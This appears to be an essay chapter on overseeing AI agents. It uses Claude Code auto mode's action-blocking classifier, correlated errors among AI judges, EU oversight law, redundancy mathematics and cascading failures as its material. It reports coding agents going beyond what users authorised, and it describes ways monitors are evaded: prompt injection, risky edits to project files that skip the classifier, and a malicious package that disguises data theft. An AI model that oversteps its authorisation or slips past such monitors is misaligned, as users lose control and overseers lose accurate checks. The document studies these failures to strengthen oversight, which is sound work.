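A monitor that reasoned at length about every action would be slow and expensive, so designers arrange checks in tiers and run the least expensive first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version of auto mode's monitor. It immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can see and undo them later. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier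 first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning at length before it decides.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
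|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose 100,000 actions reach the classifier and 100 of them are dangerous. The first check alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions and miss seven dangerous ones. Both checks together would block about 400 harmless actions and miss 17 dangerous ones. If a person spent a minute reviewing each blocked action, the reviews would take about 143 hours with one check and eight hours with two. Adding the second check would therefore save the company about 135 hours of work but let ten more dangerous actions through.

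Claude Code avoids most of that human work by sending the refusal back to the agent and telling it to find a safer way. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't receive what the agent has read. This protects it from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. But it also means the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

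When one agent delegates a task to another, the monitor checks the task as it is handed over. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as though they came from a user, so an action that no person asked for could look authorised from then on. The monitor also reviews everything the second agent did before its results go back to the first, because something the second agent read while working may have misled it.

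In the cases of missed overreach that Anthropic examined, most misses came from misjudging permission rather than failing to see danger. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether AI guardrails can judge permission by giving them the same operation under different authorisations. It uses 40 scenarios with four versions each. On 24 pairs of cases, three models judged both cases correctly 4, 20 and 23 times respectively. A monitor can therefore recognise dangerous operations well and still be nearly useless for deciding who may carry them out.

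### What the detection rates mean

The rates for Anthropic's monitor vary widely between tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to manage software systems, in which the monitor missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of these actions never reached the classifier because the agent carried them out by editing project files, and the second tier allows such edits. An engineer can undo an edit to ordinary code, but an edit to a file that controls a running system may take effect before anyone reads it.

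Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to test whether an Anthropic classifier would catch them. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

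In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor switched on. By the sampling formula, 720 failures in a row rule out only a success rate above about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The actual bound is weaker, because the attempts were ten repetitions each of 72 scenarios and so were not fully independent. Little of the result can be credited to the monitor, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when the latest Claude models ran with no monitor or other added safeguards.

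The miss rates of 7%, 11%, 17% and 81% each apply to a particular monitor and set of cases, and sometimes to an older version of the monitor. None of them gives the share of dangerous actions that the monitor misses in ordinary use. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, accepts that the monitor is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation. His example is a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some necessary files with a harmless-sounding command that steals data. He doubts that any version of the monitor could stop this, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

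Anthropic has also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the monitor. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Who checks the monitor

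People can check a monitor by judging a sample of cases themselves, without knowing how the monitor classified them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) did this for a classifier of instructions that programmers write for Claude Code. The classifier labelled whether each instruction concerned security and whether one of the tool's built-in controls could enforce it. Two people separately labelled 180 items. The classifier was right 89% of the time when it labelled an instruction as concerning security, but only 35% of the time when it labelled one as enforceable by a built-in control.

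The classifier repeatedly labelled instructions as enforceable because they mentioned a command or file that a control could block, even when the control could not check the rest of the condition. For example, "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which those controls do not inspect. As a result, the classifier greatly overstated how many instructions the controls could enforce. A single accuracy figure for both questions would have hidden this overestimate.

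A company that reviews only the actions its monitor blocks will find false alarms but not misses. Finding misses is harder because reviewers have to search the actions the monitor allowed. In the example of 100,000 actions, the two checks together let through about 99,500, of which 17 were dangerous. Reviewers would have to read about 17,500 of those allowed actions for a 95% chance of finding even one dangerous action.

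Planting known faults avoids this problem. The testers in Anthropic's experiment each received one, and a company can send dangerous actions through its monitor every day, isolated so that they do no harm. The result covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and these may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's first classifier missed 5.7% of artificial leaks but 17% of real overreach, though these are also different kinds of action. Real cases are also scarce. The 17% figure is based on only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

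A second AI model used as a monitor can read far more than people can, but it may share the first one's mistakes. A person therefore has to judge a sample independently, and it helps if she doesn't work for whoever built the monitor. This is a better use of her attention than approving commands, because she can study 180 cases carefully in a few days and what she learns applies to every action the monitor will check. The centre can keep this job as the network grows, because the sample size depends on how rare the faults are, not on the number of agents.

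### What European law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, such a system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must build in the necessary measures or specify them for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it. Depending on the risk and circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

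- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

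The article does not require a person to approve every action, and Baum and colleagues argue that limits set in advance can count as oversight under it. It also sets no minimum detection rate or maximum number of systems per overseer. A company could give its supervisors training and a stop button but only three seconds per case, although that oversight would be hard to call effective.

Making people aware of automation bias may also do little to reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts the duty to raise awareness mainly on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes. A provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but it cannot stop the deployer from making someone answer hundreds of requests a day.

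These duties have not yet taken effect. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026). For AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the amending regulation (EUR-Lex) sets a start date of 2 August 2028. For machinery, which would probably include delivery robots, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by the same date.

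Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it separately, but two people comparing the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

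## Redundancy: when a second system or a second person adds safety

The rule that two people must each confirm a face match is a form of redundancy. How much safety a second person or machine adds depends on how often both get the same case wrong, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates.

### Independent backups

Suppose a delivery robot's brake fails in 1% of stops. If a second brake is just as reliable and fails independently, the robot is without brakes in 1% of 1% of stops, or once in 10,000 instead of once in 100.

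Two brakes are enough because either one can stop the robot if the other fails. When two sensors disagree, the readings alone don't show which is wrong, but a designer can have the system go to a safe state. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results.

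A robot that has to keep moving needs a third sensor, so that it can follow the majority. If each sensor is wrong with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

At *p* = 1% this is 0.03%, three times the figure for the pair of brakes. Voting helps only if the members are usually right. Three sensors that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time. The arithmetic also holds only if a surviving unit can carry the load of the one that failed.

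### The beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent components. For example, two brakes of the same make may both slip on the same wet hill. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to include such causes in the safety analysis of nuclear reactors. It assigns a share *β* of each unit's failures to causes that disable every unit at once, and treats the rest as independent. A pair then fails with probability

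*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If each of two brakes fails 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures have causes that disable both brakes, the pair fails about 0.11% of the time. That is eleven times the rate for two brakes that fail independently. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the joint failures and would also disable a third brake of the same kind, so adding one would add almost no safety.

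| Design | All brakes fail |
|---|---|
| Two brakes, 10% of failures shared | 0.108% |
| Three brakes, 10% shared | 0.100% |
| Two brakes, 5% shared | 0.059% |
| Two brakes, 10% shared, each failing half as often | 0.052% |

The model is crude because a real cause may disable only two of three units. *β* is also hard to measure in very reliable systems because their units rarely fail together. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for life-critical software. By the earlier sampling rule, showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure.

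### Programs written separately

A second copy of a program gives little protection against faults in its code, because both copies contain the same faults. In N-version programming, separate teams instead write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority of the outputs. The method's supporters assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. On that assumption, one supporter suggested that projects could buy their software by mail order from hobbyists.

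Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

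The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, one task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Separating the teams geographically did not prevent shared faults, since those found in a preliminary analysis all affected programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more readily than common ones.

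The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some of the method's supporters attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its methods and results.

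Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

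Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs. Majority voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in any group could outvote. Of the 17,296 groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting therefore removed most of the failures that only one program had, but could not remove about 400 failures that many programs shared.

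### Shared errors in language models

Companies often use one language model to check another, or let several models vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

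Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting even to people who think independently. Whatever the cause, shared errors make the vote less reliable for a company that depends on it.

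Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that separates similarity from accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly will agree on about 81% of them by chance, mostly because both are right. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is about 0.5. Goel and colleagues also account for the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

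The models in both papers date from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

When one AI model judges another's answers, errors the two share distort the scores. A judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer, so the judges in Kim and colleagues' study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge. They underrated more accurate models because they sometimes marked those models' correct answers wrong.

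Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model). Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This is a correlation, and they say that proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

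Shared judgements can also remove an unplanned backup. A job applicant whom one company wrongly rejects can usually try another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the companies ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate.

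### What a panel of models adds

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The result never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the panel. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that, by this formula, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

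Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for instance whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A third of the pairs were among those people disagreed about most, so many people had also given some of the "wrong" answers.

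The table compares majority votes with the best single member in five tests. The first three are Kohli's, the fourth is the Colombian law benchmark, and the last comes from *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges.

| Task | Voters | Majority vote correct | Best member correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
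| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Judging answers | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The comparison somewhat understates the value of voting, because a company may not know in advance which model is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first task, so the vote scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly chosen judge would on average. A company with enough known correct answers to identify the best model can usually avoid paying for the others.

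Asking the same model several times adds the least safety. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truthfulness of answers. Repeated votes by one model were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three hardly reduced errors. Varying the instructions may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave one model different reasoning strategies for competition mathematics, and this did not improve the vote.

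Backup programs add more safety when they come from different models than from the same one. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems of intermediate difficulty. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. Groups of five from different models achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, while groups from one model achieved 24%. Shared failures were most pronounced on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, so a backup is weakest on unusual cases, where the company may need it most.

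### Requiring one approval or two

A reviewer can approve a bad project or reject a good one, and adding another reviewer usually makes one of these mistakes less likely and the other more likely. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which every reviewer has to approve a project with those in which any one reviewer can. The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann applied the same distinction to NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If more offices must approve a launch, an unsafe shuttle is less likely to fly, but a safe one is more likely to stay on the ground.

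Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, and that reviewers err independently.

| Rule | Good actions passed | Bad actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 36% |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 10% |

The safer rule for two reviewers depends on the action. Requiring both to approve a shuttle launch prevents more accidents than letting either approve it alone. When a runaway machine has to be stopped, letting either reviewer order the stop is safer, because delay is the greater danger.

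Suppose 950 of every 1,000 actions are good and blocking a good one costs $20. Requiring both reviewers to approve an action, instead of either one, stops 16 more bad actions per 1,000 but also blocks 171 more good ones, at a cost of $3,420. Requiring both is therefore worthwhile if the average bad action does more than about $214 of harm.

Shared errors weaken both rules. If the two reviewers reach identical verdicts in half of all cases because they rely on the same evidence, and independent verdicts in the rest, requiring approval from both lets through 12% of bad actions instead of 4%. Requiring approval from only one prevents fewer wrongful rejections of good actions than it would with fully independent reviewers. If the reviewers always agree, both rules give the same result as one reviewer.

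Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, described earlier, allows a rough check of whether people's errors were independent of the monitor's. People's overall refusal rate was 13.6%, so if the errors had been independent, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the monitor missed. They caught six, so the commands that got past the monitor were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

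Li and Hai find that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality if errors on bad proposals are more strongly correlated than errors on good ones. When they set the number of approvals each panel required according to the harm from approving a bad proposal and from rejecting a good one, average loss fell by about 13% compared with simple majority voting. Also accounting for correlated errors brought the total reduction to about 16%. Most of the improvement therefore came from deciding which mistake was worse, which a company can do without measuring correlations.

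### When members may send conflicting messages

Counting votes is simple if everyone sees the same votes. A faulty or hostile member can prevent this by sending different messages to different members. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the difficulty as one of generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. To agree despite *f* such members, a group needs at least

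3*f* + 1

members in all, which means four to withstand one traitor and seven to withstand two.

Suppose program A tells programs B and C whether to open a bridge to robots. B receives "open" from A, but C reports that A sent "close". B cannot tell whether A sent them different messages or C's report is false.

A fourth program, D, resolves this. B, C and D send each other the message they received from A, and each follows the majority. If A is faulty, the other three have the same three reports and reach the same decision. If D is faulty, B and C each have A's true message and one accurate report of it, which outnumber D's report.

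The rule applies when a member can misreport what another told it. Smaller groups can agree if every message arrives within a known time and carries a signature that nobody can forge, because one member can then no longer invent a message from another. If messages may be late by an unknown amount, the group needs 3*f* + 1 members even with signatures, since a slow member looks just like a failed one. If members may stop working but never send false messages, 2*f* + 1 are enough even with such delays.

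Agreement does not make the decision right, since four programs that misread the same map will agree to open a bridge that is closed. The limit *f* must also be at least as large as the number of members that a single cause can corrupt. If four agents run on the same model and one malicious web page can mislead them all, the group cannot withstand that attack.

### Overlapping agencies and extra guards

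Reformers of government have often treated duplication as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make a government more reliable than any of its parts. He saw the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and its overlapping federal and state powers, as a redundant design. Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*, a study of public transport agencies in American cities. He held that a second agency can add reliability even if the two sometimes fail together. The beta-factor example supports this, since a pair that shares 10% of its failures fails about a ninth as often as a single unit.

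Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding people can reduce safety. He recounted that experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001. He objected that a hidden common cause can make several safeguards fail together, that people may rely on each other to do the work, and that they may take greater risks.

An additional guard can cause a security failure. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a force of ten has a 1% chance of including at least one such guard, and a force of 50 has nearly a 5% chance. The larger force is safer only if its extra strength against outsiders outweighs this risk. In 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi was killed by two of her bodyguards.

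People may also work less carefully when they know someone else is checking. A reviewer working alone who catches 80% of bad actions misses 20%. If she and a colleague each relax and catch only 60%, together they miss 16%, so the company has paid for a second reviewer and gained little. If each catches less than about 55%, the two together miss more than one careful reviewer would.

Taking more risks can cancel the rest of the benefit. The delivery robot's second brake cuts failed stops from 1% to 0.11%. If the director then sends robots down steep hills where they brake ten times as often, there will be slightly more failed stops than before. This may still be a sensible choice if the company wants faster deliveries, but the second brake has not made pedestrians safer.

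The replies to Sagan disagreed about how widely his argument applies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance and cannot be treated as separate technical components. He extends the point to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argues that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security, and recommends a risk-based approach. Redundancy is hard to apply to guards because ten guards who are all needed to repel an attack are not backups for each other.

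Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three objections. A simulation can show that such effects could outweigh the benefit of more guards, but not how often they do in real facilities.

Landau and Bendor's case for redundancy is strongest where the backups have different weaknesses and the people involved do not relax. A company can influence both by having reviewers judge cases without seeing each other's verdicts and by using planted faults to measure what each reviewer catches. When a person and an automated monitor check the same work, only the person is at risk of becoming careless because of the other check, so the company needs to measure the person's detection rate while the monitor is running.

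The centre should look for shared causes, because a supervisor who sees two cameras fail on one robot cannot tell whether the failures are a coincidence or part of a pattern. The centre can count joint failures across the whole fleet and compare the total with the number expected if the cameras failed independently. If each of a robot's two cameras fails in 1% of cases, the fleet should have about ten joint failures in a shift of 100,000 cases. If it has 108, about a tenth of each camera's failures have a shared cause, such as low winter sun, and a third camera facing the same way would not prevent those failures.

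## How failures spread through a network, and how they are contained

In a cascade, each failure makes further failures more likely, so a small fault can bring down most of a network. When low winter sun disables both of a robot's cameras at once, that is not a cascade, because neither failure causes the other. Some cascades pass from neighbour to neighbour, some spread when a failed unit's work shifts to the others, and some start in a system every unit depends on. An overload can also sustain itself after its original cause is gone. A measure that stops one kind of cascade can make another worse, so a company needs to know which kind it faces.

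### Contagion

Suppose a malicious program takes over one delivery robot and copies itself to others by radio. Each infected robot infects *R* others on average before someone removes the program. The first robot infects *R* others, they infect *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first robot, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

This gives an expected total of 5 infected robots at *R* = 0.8 and 20 at *R* = 0.95. Reducing *R* from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the total to 10, so small reductions in *R* matter most when it is close to 1. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can grow until few uninfected robots remain.

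The average is a poor guide to the size of any single outbreak. If infections occur at random in a large fleet and *R* is 0.95, more than half of all outbreaks end after one or two robots, but about one in 25 reaches more than 100. A company could easily see ten small outbreaks in a row and wrongly conclude that the problem was harmless.

In January 2003 a program called Slammer spread between computers that ran Microsoft database software with a known flaw. Microsoft had released a repair six months earlier. At first, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers and reached about 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Nobody could organise a response that quickly, so a computer's safety depended mostly on the protection that administrators had installed beforehand.

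Other failures spread to a component only after several of its neighbours have failed. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) models this kind of spread in infrastructure, fads and social norms. Each member of a random network changes state once the share of its neighbours that have changed reaches a threshold.

Suppose a delivery robot's software stops it when at least a quarter of the robots in radio contact with it have stopped. A robot with four contacts stops after one of them does, while a robot with ten contacts stops only after three. A single failure can therefore spread widely only if enough of the robots with four or fewer contacts are in contact with each other. In a very large random network with this threshold, Watts's condition implies that a single failure can spread widely when robots have between about 1.1 and 3.9 contacts on average.

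Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* explains why a single failure can cascade only when the number of links is between a lower and an upper limit. With too few links, the network is in separate pieces and a failure cannot spread from one to another. With many links, most members have so many stable neighbours that one failure is not enough to make them fail too, though several failures at once can still start a cascade. The extra radio contacts that protect the fleet from a single failure would also give a malicious program more robots to infect.

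### Load transfer

When a unit fails, its work passes to others, which can also fail if they are overloaded. Suppose five servers plan routes for the delivery fleet, each running at 85% of its capacity. If one fails, the other four would have to run at 106%. If the overload then shuts down another, the remaining three would have to run at 142%. At a normal load of 75%, the other four could handle the loss of one server by running at 94%.

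In general, *n* equal units can survive the loss of one if each normally runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity. That is 80% for five units and 95% for twenty. A larger pool therefore needs proportionally less spare capacity, but an overload can spread to more units.

When a line in a power grid goes out of service, electricity immediately takes the remaining paths, without anyone having to reassign the load. On 14 August 2003, a cascade of this kind cut off power to about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio.

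The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working at 2:14 pm, and the operators did not notice. The server that ran it failed at 2:41. A backup server took over its programs, including the stalled alarm software, and failed 13 minutes later. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut off, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Their power moved to other lines, and smaller lines began to overload and fail. Shortly before 4:06, another major line shut off, and the cascade spread beyond Ohio. By 4:13 it had shut down more than 500 generators.

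A joint American and Canadian task force concluded that operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last major line failed. The blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts, roughly 40 times as much. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour to act after the first of three lines failed, but without alarms they did not realise that the grid was in trouble. Other grid operators telephoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's staff largely discounted the calls because their own screens looked normal. The organisation responsible for monitoring the wider region also lacked a working analysis of the grid for much of the afternoon.

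Load transfer explains the last few minutes well, but not the hour before them, when trees and missing alarms mattered more. When an alarm system sends nothing, operators can't tell whether the network is healthy or the alarm system has failed. A regular test signal would distinguish the two cases.

### A shared control plane

A fleet's control plane is the set of shared systems that configure, direct and monitor the fleet, separate from the systems that do its work. A fault in the control plane can reach every unit without passing from one unit to the next, so even units with ample spare capacity can stop.

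On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads in Wuhan, China. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police received the first reports at 8:57 pm and later cited a suspected system failure. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 vehicles had stopped. Some passengers reportedly remained inside for nearly two hours.

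Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. One passenger, stuck on an elevated ring road, repeatedly called customer service but got no answer. He could open the doors but stayed in the car because of the traffic.

The published explanations conflict. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost their link to Baidu's central system. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary from July, also blames a broken link, which it says triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers who wanted to collect data had ordered moving cars to stop. In late July,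 The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) noted that neither the government nor Baidu had published details of the cause. Baidu still had not published any by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The cause affects which remedy would work. If the link broke, each car needed a better fallback state. A fallback state is what a unit does when it loses contact or instructions, or when its confidence drops. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If engineers sent an order, Baidu needed a limit on how many cars one order could reach. In either case, a car designed not to stop in a traffic lane would have been safer.

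The consequences spread to companies whose cars had kept running. Regulators stopped issuing new licences in April, so no company could add robotaxis, start a trial or enter another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators gradually resumed licensing after an industry-wide review ended in late June. Baidu's cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, as China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports.

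A far larger failure of this kind began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. The software was built to read 21 pieces of data but received only 20, and computers crashed when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

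The control plane could deliver a faulty file to millions of machines within minutes, but it could not reliably deliver the correction, because many of the computers crashed each time they restarted, before they could receive it. Technicians had to repair these by hand. Customers who had chosen to run an older version of the software for safety were not protected, because that choice did not apply to configuration files. CrowdStrike had sent those files to everyone at once so that its software could recognise new attacks quickly.

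### Overload that outlasts its cause

Repairing the original fault may not end an outage if the network has built up too much work in the meantime. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery robots needs a new permit from headquarters every 100 minutes, and headquarters can process 20 requests a minute. The robots normally send ten requests a minute, half of what headquarters can handle. After a long power cut, all the permits have expired and every robot sends a request at once. A robot that gets no answer within ten minutes sends a new request and can no longer use a reply to the old one.

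In the first ten minutes, headquarters issues 200 permits. The other 800 robots then send new requests, but their old ones are still ahead in the queue and take 40 minutes to process. By then the new requests have expired too. Although the power is back, headquarters keeps working at full speed without issuing another valid permit. If someone empties the queue and lets only 200 robots apply every ten minutes, the remaining 800 have permits 40 minutes later.

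Something similar happened in October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (AWS, 2025) traces the outage to a fault in the system that published internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program drew up plans of addresses, and three identical programs in different places could each publish them, so that publishing would continue if one failed.

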